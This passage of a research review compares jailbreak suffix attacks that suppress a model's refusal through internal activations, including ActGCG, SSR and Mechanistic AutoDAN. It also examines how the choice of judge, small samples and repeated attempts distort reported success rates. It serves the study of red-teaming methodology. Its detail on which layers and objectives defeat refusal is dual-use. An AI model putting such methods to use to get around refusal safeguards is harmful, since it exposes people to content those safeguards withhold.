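| All | All layers, all positions | It has copies throughout the model | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Standard GCG | The output | None | 0.76 | 0.76 |

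These rates count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Judges that check for harmful content scored every suffix below 10%, and they differed on whether Single or All scored higher.

The earlier figures come from *Improving GCG*, a Harvard course paper by Kehe, Cakar and Guan (2025). Suppressing refusal at a single site worked best there. An abstract of the same work for the ICLR 2026 conference, *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, reports the same ranking and concludes that refusal is "causally localized rather than redundantly distributed". Cakar and colleagues reported the opposite ranking in a symposium paper published in June 2026. Global suppression worked better than a single site, and they inferred that refusal is distributed across the model. A preprint from July keeps this conclusion. Apart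 from the title and the two sentences giving the result and the inference, the abstracts are almost word for word the same.

The researchers don't explain the reversal, but their methods differed between versions. The course paper measured each layer against its own refusal direction and optimised the suffixes on different prompts. The first difference doesn't explain the results well. It should affect the two objectives that cover all layers, Token and All, but Token rose by only 2 points while Layer, which uses one layer, rose by 10. The change in prompts could have affected any of the objectives.

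The order could also be due to chance, because GCG samples its token swaps at random, each figure comes from the one suffix with the lowest loss, and the searches ran for only 200 steps. Several runs of each objective would show how much the rates vary. Without them, neither ranking is strong evidence about how the model represents refusal.

### Two readings of a global advantage

Even if the 2026 ranking holds up, it has two possible explanations. Cakar and colleagues attribute it in their abstract to refusal being distributed, but when discussing their results they also allow that a wider objective may give the optimiser a richer gradient.

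An objective that covers the whole model would succeed more often than one that targets a single site, whether refusal is controlled at that site or copied throughout the model. The success rates could be identical in the two cases. If one site controls refusal, a search aimed at it may still make little progress in 200 steps, because many token swaps barely affect that site. The global objective can reward swaps that make progress elsewhere, and some of that progress may carry forward to the site that matters. If refusal is copied throughout the model, the single-site search may suppress its target completely and still fail because the other copies are intact.

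A suffix can fail because the search didn't reach its target or because reaching the target doesn't stop refusal, and a success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. A researcher could distinguish them by measuring the projection at the single site after each search. If the single-site suffix left a lower projection there than the global suffix did, but the model still refused more often with it, then suppressing that site is not enough. SSR's result for layer 5 is evidence of this kind. If the global suffix left the lower projection there, a better gradient would be the simpler explanation for its higher success rate.

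Kehe and colleagues calculated the distance, across the whole model, between the activations that each suffix produced and those of the ablated model without a suffix. It was about 390 for Single and 430 for All, compared with 360 when they added no suffix and did not ablate. Both suffixes therefore moved the model further from the ablated state, presumably because extra text changes much besides refusal. These totals can't show what happened at the chosen site.

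The 2026 ranking also fits the distributed reading poorly in one respect. If refusal were spread over many layers, extending the objective from one layer to all of them should help even at one position, but Token did worse than Single and no better than standard GCG. In SSR, adding layers at the last position did help. SSR used a few chosen layers with a probe for each, whereas Token averages squared projections over every layer, which gives most of the weight to layers with large projections. A layer with a projection of 10 counts 100 times as much as a layer with a projection of 1, so an objective that includes more layers doesn't necessarily cover the model more evenly.

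Editing activations directly takes the optimiser out of the comparison, and the results differ between models:

- *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) removed a refusal direction at layer 15, at every position in the prompt. On 64 harmful prompts, the average log-odds of refusal (positive when refusal is more likely than not) fell from 4.9 to −4.1. Removing the direction at all layers lowered them to −12.6.
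- *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) replaced activations at one layer in seven cases where a 64-layer model had refused. Replacing only the final position removed the refusal in four or five cases, depending on the layer. Replacing the last 22 positions removed it in all seven.
- *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found no single direction that removed refusal in GPT-OSS-20B. The direction taken from the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals. Another removed 88%, but only by making the model incoherent.

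The first two results suggest that editing one layer can be enough if the edit covers enough positions. This is less useful for a suffix search because the first edit included the request's own tokens, which a suffix can't alter. The GPT-OSS result concerns how refusal is distributed over directions instead of layers. An objective built on one direction could fail on such a model even if it covered every layer.

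### Accurate probes can be poor guides

Collu and colleagues first chose the layer where a probe was most accurate, but found that this didn't work well. Their attack, Mechanistic AutoDAN, adapts AutoDAN, a search that repeatedly rewords a handwritten jailbreak template and keeps the best versions. AutoDAN scores each version by the probability that the model's reply opens agreeably. Mechanistic AutoDAN instead runs the model only up to a chosen layer and scores each version by a probe's estimate of refusal there.

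The attack's success varied with the layer of the probe it used, even though probe accuracy was similar across most layers. On Qwen 3.6 27B, which has 64 layers, attacks using probes at the first layer succeeded on 28 to 32% of requests, and those using probes at layer 10 succeeded on 79 to 82%. The most accurate linear probe in the first half of the model, at layer 32, had an accuracy of 99.5%, but attacks using it succeeded on 73% of requests, slightly fewer than with the linear probe at layer 10.

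A probe's accuracy is measured on ordinary prompts, but during a search it must rank the unusual prompts that the search produces. An early probe may recognise harmful requests largely by their vocabulary. Swapping in synonyms would then improve the prompt's score without changing how later layers interpret the request. Collu and colleagues suggest more generally that the refusal signal has to develop through several layers before it can guide a search.

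Mechanistic AutoDAN's success with layer 10 is consistent with SSR's failure with layer 5. Mechanistic AutoDAN rewords a whole template, while SSR had three tokens to work with. It also runs the best candidates through the full model in every round and stops when a judge accepts an answer, so its test for success doesn't depend on one layer alone.

On smaller models, the choice of layer hardly mattered. Attacks using first-layer probes succeeded 93 to 96% of the time on Llama 3.2 3B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. When Collu and colleagues reversed the score, so that the search kept the versions most likely to be refused, it still succeeded about 90% of the time or more. Most of the success evidently came from rewording and repeated attempts, so it is little evidence of where these models represent refusal. The evidence for layer 10 comes only from 100 requests to the 27-billion-parameter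 model, and the group tried only a few of that model's layers because of the cost.

Another way to choose a layer is by its effect on the output. Winninger and colleagues describe a method that estimates how much each layer's update directly favours words that begin a refusal over words that begin an agreement. This method would underrate an early layer that influences refusal only through later layers.

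## Can a suffix reproduce the effect of a steering vector?

Akar designed ActGCG to test whether a suffix can replace a steering vector. Many of the experiments look at whether the model answers English prompts in German, which is easy to check and requires no judgement about harm.

### Steering a model into German

Akar built the German vector from the same questions and answers in German and English, by averaging the difference between the two languages' activations near the end of each answer. ActGCG targets the activations this vector produces at the template markers, so its objective contains no German text and doesn't score the model's answer.

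On Gemma-2-2B, Akar searched for a separate suffix for each of 30 prompts and used a language-detection program to check the answers.

| Method | What it does | German answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct steering | Adds the vector at the markers | 90% |
| ActGCG | Matches the steered activations at the markers | 86.7% |
| SSR's cosine objective, all markers | Matches an angle with the vector | 53.3% |
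| SSR's cosine objective, last token only | Matches an angle with the vector | 40% |
| GCG | Makes a German opening probable | 36.7% |

ActGCG succeeded on 26 prompts and direct steering on 27, so on this model the suffixes worked almost as well as steering. Because SSR's original objective uses only the last token of the prompt, Akar also ran a version that uses all the markers. This version succeeded on four more prompts than the original but ten fewer than ActGCG, which Akar takes as a sign that matching an angle is a weaker objective than matching the whole activation.

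The GCG result is of limited use because Akar tried only one target opening, "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"). Akar notes that other phrases might do better. On Qwen3-1.7B, the same opening worked for 83.3% of prompts, compared with 96.7% for ActGCG.

German may also be an easy case, because a user can ask for it in ordinary text. Akar started the search from "Please answer in German" instead of a row of x's, and the success rates on four models stayed the same or fell slightly. The thesis gives no success rate for that instruction on its own, which would be a useful baseline.

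### What the suffix has to match

Many steering methods add the vector to every token the model writes. Akar's direct steering edited only the markers and still produced German 90% of the time, so a brief edit is enough for this behaviour. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) found the same for other behaviours. Across four models and five tasks, steering a short span starting at the last prompt token often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, and did less damage to general abilities. Sometimes a single token was enough. Later tokens can attend to the edited activations, and the first words of an answer influence the rest.

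This makes the imitation more feasible, since the suffix has to match the vector's effect at only a few positions. Zhu and Zhu also prove a more direct link between text and steering. If the activations that an attention head reads are held fixed, and the head's weights meet a certain condition, adding a token to the prompt changes the head's output exactly as some shift in an existing token's activation would. But ActGCG needs the converse, text that matches a given shift, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that such text exists. The theorem also covers only one layer, and the match generally becomes less accurate as the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens grows.

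Akar's experiments with prefixes suggest that matching more positions is harder in practice too. Text placed before a request can change the request's own activations, so a prefix could in principle imitate steering both there and at the markers. At the strength used for the main German results, prefixes that had to match only the markers produced German for 60% of prompts, compared with 33% for prefixes that also had to match the request.

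Akar also ran the experiment in reverse. For each German suffix, Akar measured the change it caused in the activations at the markers, then removed the suffix and added that change back as a steering vector. Vectors recovered from individual suffixes produced German for 50% of prompts at their original strength and 63% at double strength. A single vector averaged over all 30 suffixes raised these rates to 67% and 80%. Averaging probably cancels changes specific to one prompt or one string of tokens and keeps the changes the suffixes have in common.

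The 50% success rate is surprisingly low, because these vectors are the changes the suffixes made, and the suffixes themselves succeeded 86.7% of the time. One explanation is that the model can still read the suffix's tokens while it writes its answer, so the markers carry only part of the effect. Another is that the total change may have been too large, because Akar added the changes at four layers and each addition carries forward to the later layers.

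### A weaker target for refusal

To steer against refusal, Akar reversed the refusal direction and again added it at the markers. On 22 harmful requests to Gemma-2-2B, direct steering succeeded 23% of the time at a strength of 0.5, 50% at 1.0 and 1.5, and 41% at 2.0, according to HarmBench's classifier. ActGCG, using the target with strength 1.0, succeeded on 27.3% of the requests. It did better than GCG on this model but not on Qwen3-1.7B.

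A suffix may succeed more often than direct steering, because it never matches its target exactly and the differences may help. Akar describes the success of direct steering as a cap on what the suffix can achieve, which is a reasonable expectation but not a strict limit. When Akar checked only for stock refusal phrases, the suffixes avoided them on 91% of requests, compared with 82% for direct steering.

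The weaker target seems to explain most of the gap between the two behaviours. On German, the suffixes succeeded 96% as often as direct steering. If they had matched that ratio on refusal, they would have succeeded on about 48% of requests instead of 27.3%. The weaker target therefore accounts for about 38 of the 59 percentage points between ActGCG's German and refusal results, leaving 21 for other causes. Some of that remainder could be chance, because 21 points is only four or five of the 22 requests and Akar ran most experiments with a single random seed.

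This calculation also treats the two success rates as comparable. An answer counts towards the German success rate if it is in German, even if it is wrong or useless. HarmBench's classifier applies a higher standard, because it requires the answer to contain the harmful content requested.

At least some of the difficulty comes from the refusal vector itself. With direct steering at strength 1.0 and no suffix search, 82% of the answers avoided stock refusal phrases but only 50% counted as successes on HarmBench, so at least 32% contained no stock refusal and still failed. Akar also found no strong difference between the losses for German and refusal when one suffix had to work for many prompts, and suggests that the refusal vector may have more to do with avoiding certain phrases than with complying.

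### Soft suffixes

A suffix may fail because the target is poor or because the search did not find the right tokens. One way to distinguish these causes is to test a soft suffix, made of arbitrary vectors that replace vectors from the model's vocabulary. An optimiser can adjust these vectors gradually, so they should get closer to the target than any real text. Akar optimised soft suffixes for the same 30 German prompts, using the same loss as ActGCG.

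| Model | Steering strength of the target | Real tokens | Soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.0 | 53.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0 | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0 | 80% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.0 | 96.7% | 70% |

For Gemma at strength 1.0, soft suffixes optimised towards the target worked for 29 of the 30 prompts (96.7%), so the target was clearly good enough. Suffixes made of real tokens worked for 16 (53.3%), a gap unlikely to be due to chance, so the main obstacle was the search over tokens. Running the model at higher numerical precision raised the real-token rate to 70%, which is still far below 96.7%. Akar considers that increase within the normal variation between seeds.

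Doubling the strength helped real tokens on both models, possibly because they cover only part of the distance to the target. Suppose a search typically gets halfway, and the model switches to German once its activation has moved 2 units. A target 3 units away then produces a shift of 1.5, which isn't enough, while a target 6 units away produces a shift of 3. Soft tokens can get much closer to the target, so exaggerating it helps them little and may make them overshoot. On Qwen at strength 2.0, many of the soft suffixes led to empty answers. Akar says the vector was probably too strong. *Why Steering Works* (2026) makes a similar assumption in its model of steering, that stronger steering moves activations further from those the network normally produces and makes its output less reliable.

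A closer match is therefore not always better. The Qwen suffixes made of real tokens may have worked better at strength 2.0 because they couldn't fully reach the target.

Soft suffixes don't offer an easy way to find real ones. When Akar replaced each soft token with the nearest token in the vocabulary, the resulting text produced no German answers.

Akar tested soft suffixes only on German, so for refusal there is no equally direct way to separate problems with the target from problems with the search. Indirect evidence suggests that the search was also a problem for refusal. Doubling the number of search steps raised the success rate from 27.3% to 31.8% on Gemma and from 40.9% to 54.5% on Qwen3-1.7B. A single suffix that Akar optimised for 22 requests at once worked on 45.5% of them on Gemma, close to the 50% for direct steering. Real tokens can therefore come close to direct steering,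 even though the searches for individual requests fell well short. Exaggerating the target had helped with German, but for refusal the success rate fell as the strength rose above 1.0.

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) made a preliminary attempt at soft tokens for refusal on Llama 3.2 1B and couldn't reproduce the steered answers. But they placed the soft tokens before the request, and Akar's best German prefixes (67%) also did worse than suffixes. Their result is therefore weak evidence of what a soft suffix could achieve with ActGCG's objective.

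### Why an exact match is impossible

Mishra and colleagues' main result appears to contradict Akar's. They prove that, almost surely, no prompt can exactly reproduce the activations of a steered model. With a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, there are finitely many prompts, so text can produce only finitely many activations at any layer and position. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and a prompt could match the steered model only if adding the steering vector to one of them landed exactly on another.

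Mishra and colleagues prove that, for common model designs, the steered activation of one prompt almost surely differs from the ordinary activation of another. They treat the distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it must be zero either for every choice of weights or only on a set of choices with probability zero. They rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. The proof covers difference-of-means vectors as well as random ones. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations would then almost surely differ at the next.

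The theorem rules out exact matches but not close ones. Suppose text could produce only activations with whole-number entries. Steering (4, 3) by (−5.5, 0) would give (−1.5, 3), which no text could match. But (−1, 3) is half a unit away, and it would have the same effect if the model stopped refusing whenever the first entry was negative. ActGCG needs only this kind of approximate match. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close a prompt can get.

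Their experiments on three small models, including Llama 3.2 1B, also attempted a harder task than ActGCG does. They steered 10 prompts for each behaviour at every token position, then tried to recover text from the activations by testing the whole vocabulary for each token in turn. This method recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. No suffix could have passed this test, because the test includes the request's own activations, which a suffix can't change.

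Another of their experiments shows that a prompt can stop a model refusing, as steering does, without producing similar activations. They put examples of answered harmful requests before a new one, a known way of getting past refusal. With 32 or more examples, Llama 3.2 1B began to answer, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. Imitating steering also doesn't guarantee success, since Akar reports that some suffixes matched the refusal target closely and still failed.

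Mishra and colleagues conclude that successful steering is not in itself evidence that a model is vulnerable to prompts. ActGCG's results are compatible with this. A suffix can nearly always reproduce the effect of the vector for German but does so less often for another vector, so each new vector has to be tested.

### Are suffixes the more natural intervention?

Winninger and colleagues claim that suffixes have another advantage over steering because they keep the model closer to its normal operation. They compared four runs of Llama 3.2 1B on 60 harmful requests: no change, random suffixes, successful SSR suffixes, and direct steering at the four layers SSR had targeted.

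In the SSR run, the average activation stayed on the harmless side of the refusal direction, even at layers the search hadn't targeted, whereas in the steered run it drifted back towards refusal. Winninger and colleagues also measured how far the distribution of activations in each run diverged from that in the unchanged run. SSR suffixes and random suffixes both caused less divergence than direct steering, especially in later layers. They infer that steering produces activations outside the model's normal range, which later layers then correct.

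This follows partly from what a suffix is, because any suffix produces activations that text can produce, and by Mishra and colleagues' theorem a steered activation almost surely isn't one of them. The experiment also measures how typical the activations are. The random suffixes came about as close to the normal distribution as the successful ones did. This complicates the claim, because the closeness may reflect only that both runs used ordinary text. A string of gibberish that stops a model refusing is also not typical of how people use the model.

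The comparison has other weaknesses. It includes only suffixes that succeeded, which could make suffixes look more stable than they usually are. The methods also ran at different strengths, with coefficients of −3 for SSR and −2 for steering. A fairer test would adjust the steering until it prevented refusals as often as the suffixes did, and then compare the activations. Finally, 60 requests is a small sample for estimating a distribution over activation vectors with thousands of dimensions.

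*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) supports part of the claim. It reports that moving activations in a straight line, as ordinary steering does, produces outputs far from those of the unedited model, while moving them along a curved path fitted to the model's own activations keeps the outputs much closer. This suggests that the problem is adding a fixed vector rather than editing activations in general, so a better edit might be as natural as a suffix.

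*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) also reports evidence that models can recover from steering. When steered off topic, Llama 3.3 70B interrupted its own answer and returned to the question in 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did so less often. This recovery happened over the course of an answer, whereas the drift in Llama 3.2 1B happened between layers, so the two may have different causes.

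The claim that suffixes are the more natural intervention is therefore plausible but rests largely on one small model. Winninger and colleagues go further and suggest using SSR to test whether a steered behaviour is natural. If the search quickly finds a suffix, the behaviour is probably natural, and if the loss gets stuck, it may not be. Akar's German results show a problem with drawing conclusions from a failed search. With a target of strength 1.0, the search on Gemma failed for almost half the prompts, which might have suggested that text couldn't reliably produce the behaviour, but with a stronger target it succeeded for 86.7% of them.

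## How much does the measured success depend on the judge?

The language-detection program that Akar used for German only occasionally mislabelled an answer, but jailbreaks are harder to check. Researchers have to define success and find a judge (a rule, a model or a person) that can apply the definition to many answers. In one of the main experiments on activation-based suffixes, the measured success rate was 91% with one judge and 1% with another.

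### What different judges measure

Suppose developers had trained a model to refuse requests for bread recipes, and a search for suffixes produced these answers:

- "I'd suggest buying your bread from a bakery."
- "Bread has been a staple food for thousands of years."
- "Mix the ingredients, let the dough rise and bake it."
- A full recipe with quantities, times and an oven temperature.

None of the four responses contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". Only the last two engage with the request, and only the full recipe provides what the developers wanted the model to withhold. If the request were dangerous, a response as complete as the recipe would be harmful.

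Phrase matching searches the answer for stock refusals. It takes little compute and is repeatable, but it would count all four bread answers as successes. It can also miss a real success if the answer includes an apology or a disclaimer. The result depends on which part of the answer the program searches. Winninger and colleagues describe a GCG suffix that made Gemma 2 2B announce the requested tutorial and then decline to provide it in the next sentence. A check of the first few words would have counted this as a success.

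Llama Guard is a safety classifier, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and it doesn't judge whether an answer delivers what the user asked for. Winninger and colleagues found that a classifier of this kind wrongly flagged a joke program with placeholder passwords and no real information, and passed an answer that they considered a genuine jailbreak. The HarmBench classifier is a version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to decide whether an answer is a successful jailbreak. According to *SoK* (2025), a security analysis of GPT and DeepSeek models, HarmBench's developers checked the classifier's accuracy against hand-labelled answers.

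A model judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions for scoring answers, so what it measures depends on those instructions. Akar tried GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges, but their safety classifiers made it difficult to get scores. The thesis instead uses HarmBench's Llama classifier, which Akar chose over a Mistral version because more researchers use it. Its wider use makes results easier to compare but is not evidence that the Llama version is more accurate.

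Human reviewers can check whether an answer is correct and useful, but they are slow and still need a definition of success. Researchers therefore tend to use them for ambiguous cases, or to check an automated judge on a sample.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate, because it can make the same mistakes every time. *LatentBreak* (2025), another attack guided by internal activations, was tested with three random seeds on 159 HarmBench behaviours. The success rates varied little, and the paper concludes that the HarmBench classifier is highly consistent and therefore a reliable choice. The paper also compares the classifier with a GPT-4 judge on Llama 2 7B, which is a more relevant check, although two judges can share a bias.

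### Activation-Guided GCG under three judges

Cakar and colleagues scored the same answers from Llama 2 7B in three ways. In the table, the "Signed" objective uses the signed projection at a single site, and the other objectives minimise the squared projection over different parts of the model.

| Method | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
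| Direct ablation | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Single | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Signed | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Layer | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Token | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Standard GCG | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Even without a suffix, 39% of the answers contained none of the listed refusal phrases, yet neither classifier found a harmful answer among them. The model was probably refusing in words that the list didn't include. Phrase matching therefore counts many failures as successes, and a method's score means little unless compared with this baseline.

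The global objective, All, raised the phrase-matching score by 52 percentage points and the HarmBench score by 1. About 90% of the resulting answers contained no listed refusal phrase but still failed HarmBench. These answers could be reworded refusals, gibberish, changes of subject or attempts at the request with no harmful content, and the rates alone don't show which.

HarmBench accepted 62% of the ablated model's answers, so the classifiers do not reject almost everything this model writes. Cakar and colleagues describe the global objective's 0.91 as approaching the ablation ceiling of 0.98. On HarmBench, however, the global objective scores 0.01 and ablation scores 0.62, so the suffix removed the stock phrases without reproducing the main effect of ablation.

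Token and standard GCG both scored 0.76 by phrase matching, but neither classifier labelled any of their answers harmful. Any added text might raise the phrase-matching score by changing how the model words its refusals. The comparison doesn't include a random suffix of the same length, which would show how much of the increase comes from this effect.

The inference that refusal is distributed is based on All beating Single, but the two classifiers give opposite rankings. With 100 test prompts, the gap would be only three answers in either direction. Searches longer than 200 steps might also have produced more harmful answers.

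Cakar and colleagues acknowledge that phrase matching can err in both directions, but they used no other judge for Soft-GCG, their continuous search with an output-based objective. Soft-GCG scored 100% on the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, but they mark this result with an asterisk because the model had become incoherent. Phrase matching counts incoherent text as a success because it contains no refusals. They also cite a score of 34% on the 4-billion-parameter version as evidence that current safety training is insufficient, but it is unclear how many of the answers counted as successes were harmful.

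### Re-judging SSR

Winninger and colleagues used a stricter procedure. They filtered out explicit refusals with a word list, scored the remaining answers with a model judge guided by a few examples, and checked ambiguous cases by hand. They say SSR needs this care because it produces more varied answers than GCG, which optimises for a fixed opening.

SSR's reported failures show why phrase matching would have been inadequate. Prefixes and long suffixes could change the meaning of the request, and a large proportion of attacks led the model to answer a different question. Llama responded to nearly all of the paper's requests about bombs with recipes for cakes that offered an "explosion" of flavours. The paper treats such answers as failed jailbreaks, but phrase matching would count every one as a success.

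SSR's reported success rates, 80% or higher for the probe version, may be too high. In an August 2026 thesis, Akar ran SSR's published outputs through the HarmBench classifier and found substantially lower rates. Akar attributes the gap to the choice of judge but gives no figures for the comparison. Winninger and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

Re-judging existing outputs is a good test because the attack stays the same, so differences in search settings can't explain the result. But it doesn't show which judge was right. The original procedure may have accepted harmless answers, or HarmBench may have rejected successful attacks. Human reviewers could settle this by rating the disputed answers without knowing either verdict.

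Akar also ran new searches with SSR's cosine objective on Gemma-2-2B. With the original last-token version, none of the 22 answers contained a stock refusal, but HarmBench accepted only one (4.5%). Two of ActGCG's answers contained a stock refusal, and HarmBench accepted six. The original SSR version therefore ranks above ActGCG by phrase matching but well below it on HarmBench. These runs can't be compared directly with the published SSR rates because the prompts, layers and search settings differed.

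### A judge checked against a human

Collu and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-5-mini, against a human annotator. They took 100 answers from their attack runs, 50 that the judge had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, covering all the target models and several attack configurations. The annotator classified the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on 98 of them.

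Because half of the judge's verdicts were positive, an annotator who guessed would have agreed about half the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the two raters achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.98 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.96

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

The sample also helps to estimate how many of the reported successes were real. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of errors by model judges, corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that are true successes. In the worst case, both disagreements in Collu and colleagues' sample were answers the judge wrongly accepted. The judge's precision would then be 48 out of 50, or 96%, and the 82% success rate for the linear probe at layer 10 of the 27-billion-parameter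 model would fall to about 79%.

Mechanistic AutoDAN uses the same judge to decide when to stop searching, so a search may end on an answer that the judge accepted by mistake. The 50 accepted answers came from these searches, so the check covers such mistakes, which a test on ordinary answers would have missed.

High agreement shows that the judge applied the definition of success much as the annotator did, but the definition was fairly lenient. Because answers may be cut off after 100 tokens, the judge is instructed to accept an incomplete answer if it is heading towards harmful information. Some accepted answers might therefore have been useless if the model had finished them. The check also relied on one annotator and on answers to reworded, readable prompts. The judge could do worse on the changes of subject that SSR's suffixes often cause.

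### What 22 prompts can show

Even a perfect judge leaves the uncertainty that comes from testing few prompts. On Gemma-2-2B, ActGCG succeeded on 6 of 22 harmful requests according to HarmBench, or 27.3%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with this result. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

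where p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96. With p = 6/22 and n = 22, the interval runs from about 13% to 48%. GCG succeeded on 3 of the same requests, which gives an interval of about 5% to 33%.

These intervals overlap considerably, but since both methods attacked the same requests, a better test uses only the requests where their results differed. The evidence for ActGCG would be strongest if it succeeded on every request GCG did, plus three more. Even then, if the methods were equally good, all three differences would favour the same method a quarter of the time, like three coin tosses all landing the same way. The result is therefore compatible with ActGCG being better or with no difference between them.

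The choice of judge has a much larger effect. Judged by phrase matching, ActGCG succeeded on 20 of the 22 requests. The interval for that rate is about 72% to 97%, which doesn't overlap with the 13% to 48% from HarmBench. Testing more prompts would narrow both intervals but wouldn't close the gap between them.

These intervals also don't account for errors by the judge or variation between random seeds. They treat the requests as a random sample, but Akar took one from each of 22 categories.

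A small number of successes should also be compared with the number obtained without a suffix. HarmBench accepted between one and three of 22 answers from each of the four models that Akar tested without a suffix, so GCG's three successes on Gemma are within the range for unmodified requests. In *SoK*, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 34% of direct requests and 33% of requests with GCG suffixes made for other models. Reporting only the second figure would credit the suffixes with answers that the model would probably have given without them.

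### Repeated attempts and selected suffixes

A success rate can be a share of attempts or a share of requests. If a researcher tries five suffixes on each of ten requests, and one suffix works for each of six requests but none works for the other four, the rate is 12% of attempts (6 of 50) or 60% of requests (6 of 10). Winninger and colleagues report both rates for their GCG baseline on Gemma 2 2B, which succeeded in 20% of attempts (44 of 218) but on 53% of requests when it had ten attempts at each. They also mark most of the results for SSR's attention version as based on several attempts, and warn that the real rates are lower.

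Success can be measured per attempt or per request. Both are valid, but the resulting rates aren't comparable. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) divides by attempts and counts a success only if at least four of five judges rate the answer harmful. Its highest rate for Claude Fable 5.1, 8.75%, would probably be higher per request, because the study includes several attacks on the same request.

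Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed answers and its errors are independent. After 100 failed attempts at one request, the chance that it has accepted at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. This especially affects best-of-N attacks, which try many variations of a request and are counted as successful if any of them works. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before the correction for the judge's precision and the lowest after it.

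Some of the gain from repetition is real, because a model that samples its words at random may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated unchanged requests and found a success rate of 100% by phrase matching, 50% according to a model judge and 42% in an informal manual review. An attack that makes many attempts should therefore be compared with the unmodified request asked equally often. This matters less for SSR, because Winninger and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token. An unchanged request would then get the same answer every time, so each further attempt uses a new suffix.

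Choosing the best of several suffixes can inflate the measured success rate even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose ten suffixes each have a true success rate of 30%. On 22 prompts, each would succeed 6 or 7 times on average, but the best of the ten would typically succeed about 10 times. Reporting only that suffix would give a success rate of 45%, which would probably fall back towards 30% on new prompts.

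Cakar and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing the suffix with the lowest training loss and testing it on separate prompts. Akar chose layers and token positions after comparing the success rates of several combinations. If those comparisons used the test prompts, Akar's final rates may be slightly too high.

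## Do activation-based objectives beat output-based search?

Activation-based objectives have beaten output-based search in some experiments and lost to it in others. The largest reported advantage is SSR's over GCG, but the objective was far from the only difference in that comparison.

A fair test of the objective alone would use the same model, requests, search algorithm, compute, number of attempts and judge for both attacks. Compute is the hardest of these to match. Researchers often allow each attack the same number of search steps, as in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), where every baseline gets 300. But a step can cost more in one attack than in another. *Claudini* (2026), which compares many suffix searches, gives each one the same budget of arithmetic operations instead, using the estimates

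forward pass = 2NT

backward pass = 4NT

A forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, excluding those that turn tokens into vectors. Suppose a request with its suffix and template takes up 60 tokens and GCG's target opening adds 20. One forward pass of GCG then takes 2N × 80 = 160N operations. A search that reads activations a third of the way through the model needs no target opening and uses only about a third of the parameters, so its forward pass takes 2 × N/3 × 60 = 40N. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, shrinks in the same proportion. This search would therefore use a quarter of GCG's compute for the same number of steps, or take four times as many steps with the same compute.

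Comparisons with GCG also depend on which published result is used as the baseline. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collects published GCG success rates on Llama 2 7B with AdvBench requests, and they range from 23.7% to 88%. A new attack with a 60% success rate would look much better than GCG compared with the lowest figure and much worse compared with the highest. *Sockpuppetting* suggests that GCG's randomness is the likely cause of this range, although differences in settings and judges could also contribute.

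Output-based search can also do better than standard GCG. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) run several short searches and continue only the promising ones. They report that this gives several GCG-based methods higher success rates in less time. AdvPrefix, one of the baselines in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, keeps GCG's search but replaces the standard opening with one that the model is more likely to produce and to follow with a real answer. An activation-based objective that beats standard GCG might still do worse than one of these methods.

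### SSR against nanoGCG

Winninger and colleagues compared the three versions of SSR with nanoGCG, an open-source implementation of GCG with several improvements. The table gives each method's success rates on four small models.

| Model | SSR, probes | SSR, steering | SSR, attention | nanoGCG | No suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0 |
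| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0 |

The gaps on the two Llama models are too large to be due to chance. On the 3-billion-parameter model, for instance, nanoGCG failed in all 24 attempts. If its true success rate were 12%, it would fail 24 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so its true rate is probably well below the 80% for SSR's probe version.

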